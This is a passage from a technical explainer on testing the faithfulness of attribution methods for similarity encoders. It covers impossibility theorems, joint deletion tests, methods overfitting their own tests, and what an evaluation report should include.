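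None of these studies tested a similarity model, and no comparable study seems to have done so. The edited-model design would also work for one. A researcher could plant the marker "zorvex" in one copy of an encoder and a second marker, "quilby", in another. The two copies could then give the same high score to two texts that each contain both words, but for different reasons. A measure applied to the first copy should rate an explanation that links the two occurrences of "zorvex" as more faithful than one that links the two occurrences of "quilby".

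A check on a measure of links should use an unfaithful explanation that has the correct total for each word, like the multiplied table in the flights example. One-sided deletion would then rank the two tables equally, while joint deletion would rank the correct table higher. Comparing the correct table with random numbers would hide this difference, because both tests would usually rank the correct table higher.

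### What attributions provably can't tell us

Even a perfect measure wouldn't help if an attribution lacked the information the user needs. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this can happen to attributions with two popular properties, completeness and linearity. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the number its own function would give it. Integrated gradients, the single-output relative of integrated Jacobians, has both properties, as does SHAP.

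The theorem concerns how the output responds when one feature changes a little, for instance whether a small increase raises or lowers it. It makes these assumptions:

- The feature has a continuous range of values, and the reference lies at least partly outside the small range in question.
- The model belongs to a class rich enough to combine any chosen behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Ordinary rectifier networks of moderate size can do this.
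- The user relies only on the attribution to decide between two possible behaviours.

Call the two behaviours "rising" and "falling". Specificity is the probability that the user correctly identifies a rising model, and sensitivity is the probability that the user correctly identifies a falling one, each taken for the least favourable model of its kind. The theorem states:

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

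Flipping a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, so no way of reading the attribution can guarantee a better result than guessing.

A model with one feature is enough to see why. The reference is 0, the actual input is 1, and straight lines join these outputs:

| Input | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Model B | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Completeness requires an attribution of 3 − 0 = 3 for both models, but increasing the input slightly from 1 raises A's output and lowers B's.

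This is a worst-case result, and trained networks might be easier to explain than the theorem's examples. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. In almost every experiment, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing, both at finding which direction of change would raise the output and at finding which features the output was sensitive to. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. The image result is less worrying than it seems, because the features were single pixels, which few users ask about.

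Their reply to the problem is to define the question and test the model on it directly. Suppose a user wants to know whether a feature matters within a range of width δ, and the output never changes faster than L times the change in the feature. For an effect of size ε, n random queries in that range never give a false alarm, and they find the effect with probability:

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

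With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five queries detect the effect 92 percent of the time. The number of queries needed rises steeply when several features can change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity of over 90 percent requires about 20,000 queries.

Questions about similarity scores can take much less computation to answer. For example, a tester needs only one new embedding to find out whether deleting the word "cheap" from a query would lower its score. An attribution is then most useful for suggesting which of many words or pairs to test.

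### What follows for pair attributions

The theorem covers attributions that give each feature one number. It therefore applies to an explanation that holds the partner fixed, provided the method is complete and linear. A pair table contains more information, and the theorem alone doesn't show that this information is useless.

The same example extends to integrated Jacobians. Let models A and B be encoders with a single coordinate, and let the partner's embedding be 1 and its reference's embedding be 0. The pair table then has one entry, 3 × 1 = 3, for both encoders. Extra features that the encoders ignore would add only zeros. So two encoders can have identical pair tables even though the same small change raises one encoder's similarity score and lowers the other's.

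This doesn't extend to every pair method. The example needs encoders with biases, and BiLRP's contributions are guaranteed to add up to the similarity score only when the encoder has none. The example also doesn't show that any particular trained encoder behaves this way.

The result also doesn't rule out every use of the table. With a single reference, the theorem applies only when that reference lies outside the range in question, so it doesn't cover replacing a feature with its reference value. In the example, setting the feature to 0 lowers both scores by 3, as the table predicts. When several parts work in combination, even these predictions can fail, but a deletion test can check them.

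*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a related impossibility result for much simpler functions with only one group of correlated features, and proposes assigning numbers to groups of features instead of single features. A pair table partly does this, but it has no entry for two words in the same query that duplicate each other.

### When a method fits its own test

Deletion tests can be too favourable to methods that use deletion themselves. For example, Baniecki and colleagues fitted FIxLIP to masked inputs and judged it partly on masked inputs too. Testing on new masks shows that the method hasn't memorised the old ones, but it doesn't reveal errors caused by masking itself, because those errors occur with both sets of masks.

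The toy encoder whose fourth coordinate grows by 3 with each gap is a severe example of this problem. A surrogate predicts every masked score exactly if it has a constant of 81, a weight of −27 for each word, and a weight of 9 plus the true product for each pair. Its error is therefore zero on any new masks the tester draws.

But the surrogate's pair value for "Paris" and "Rome" is 8.5. If the tester instead replaces the words with "please", and the encoder gives "please" a zero vector and registers no gap, the joint effect is −0.5. The surrogate's value for every word pair is 9 too high, and no mask-based test could have shown this.

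Optimising for several measures at once doesn't remove the difficulty. Shanklin and colleagues mention DeepFaith, which trains an explainer using ten faithfulness measures. A good result on any of them would be weak evidence that the explanations are faithful in other respects.

Fitting a method to its test is fine if the test measures exactly what the user wants to know. A table of measured joint deletion effects gets a perfect result in a joint deletion test, and it's useful to someone who wants those effects. To support a broader claim, the tester has to hold back a kind of test as well as a set of inputs. For example, a method fitted to masks could be tested on natural word swaps, as long as nobody used swaps to tune it.

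### Which claims survive a conflict

Suppose a tester evaluates a pair attribution on 400 query and document pairs from a search encoder that ranks by dot product. These results are invented:

| Test | Explanation | Control | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness: average gap from the score | 0.003 | none needed | pass |
| Deleting query words: area (lower is better) | 0.31 ± 0.02 | 0.52 (random words) | pass |
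| Deleting document words: area (lower is better) | 0.35 ± 0.02 | 0.50 (random words) | pass |
| Joint deletion: rank correlation between entries and joint effects | 0.22 ± 0.05 | 0.24 (multiplied word totals) | fail |

The control for joint deletion is a table made by multiplying the explanation's own word totals, which discards its information about links. The original explanation does no better than this control, so its links add no detectable information beyond the word totals. A random table would have been too weak a control, because a correlation of 0.22 would have looked like a modest success against it.

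Before rejecting the links, the tester should check that the joint deletion test itself is sound. The explanation must divide up the dot product and not the cosine, gaps in both texts must not make them look similar, and the tester should also remove groups of words in case some duplicate each other. If the failure persists, the results support some claims and not others:

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
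| The entries add up to the pair's score | survives |
| The words with the highest totals affect this score most | survives, for the kind of removal tested |
| Removing a word lowers the score by its total | untested, since the area depends only on the order |
| "Flights" raised the score by matching "airfare" | falls |
| The explanation is faithful | too vague to judge |

Three passes out of four could make the explanation seem mostly faithful, but for someone who wants to know which words matched, it has failed the only relevant test. The same approach works for other conflicts:

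1. Write down each claim and the test for it before seeing any results.
2. Discard a test if it can't distinguish a correct explanation from an incorrect one on a model with known reasons.
3. If sound tests of the same claim disagree, limit the claim to the conditions under which it held, or call it unresolved.
4. If tests of different claims disagree, judge each claim separately and don't average the results.

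The first step matters because three measures, two ways of removing words and two scores give twelve possible tests. If the tests were independent and the method were no better than chance, at least one would reach the usual 0.05 significance threshold 46 percent of the time.

Low agreement between measures is a concern only if they are supposed to test the same claim. Shanklin and colleagues point out that even a reliable measure can specify the wrong requirement for the user's purpose.

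### What to report

Another tester should be able to repeat the evaluation and see how far its conclusions extend. That requires at least the following:

- The model version, including the tokenizer, any limit on text length, and any change made for the explanation, such as shifted or compressed embeddings. For an online service, the date of the test is also necessary, because the provider may replace the model.
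- The score that the explanation is about, such as a dot product, a cosine, a lead over another document, or a match decision with its threshold.
- The pairs, with their number, how the tester chose them, and separate results for high, low and near-threshold scores.
- The reference input and its measured scores with the real inputs and with the other reference.
- The removal operator, whether it acts on one input or both, and whether the method used the same operator to produce or tune its explanations.
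- The controls, including random choices of the same size and shape, a ranking made without the model, and multiplied word totals for any claim about links.
- The intervals for differences between methods on the same pairs, along with the spread between pairs. If 400 pairs come from only 20 queries, the tester should calculate the intervals by resampling queries, because results for the same query tend to be alike.
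- The failures, including tests that the explanation didn't pass, pairs for which the calculation didn't converge, and any tests or pairs that the tester dropped, with the reasons.
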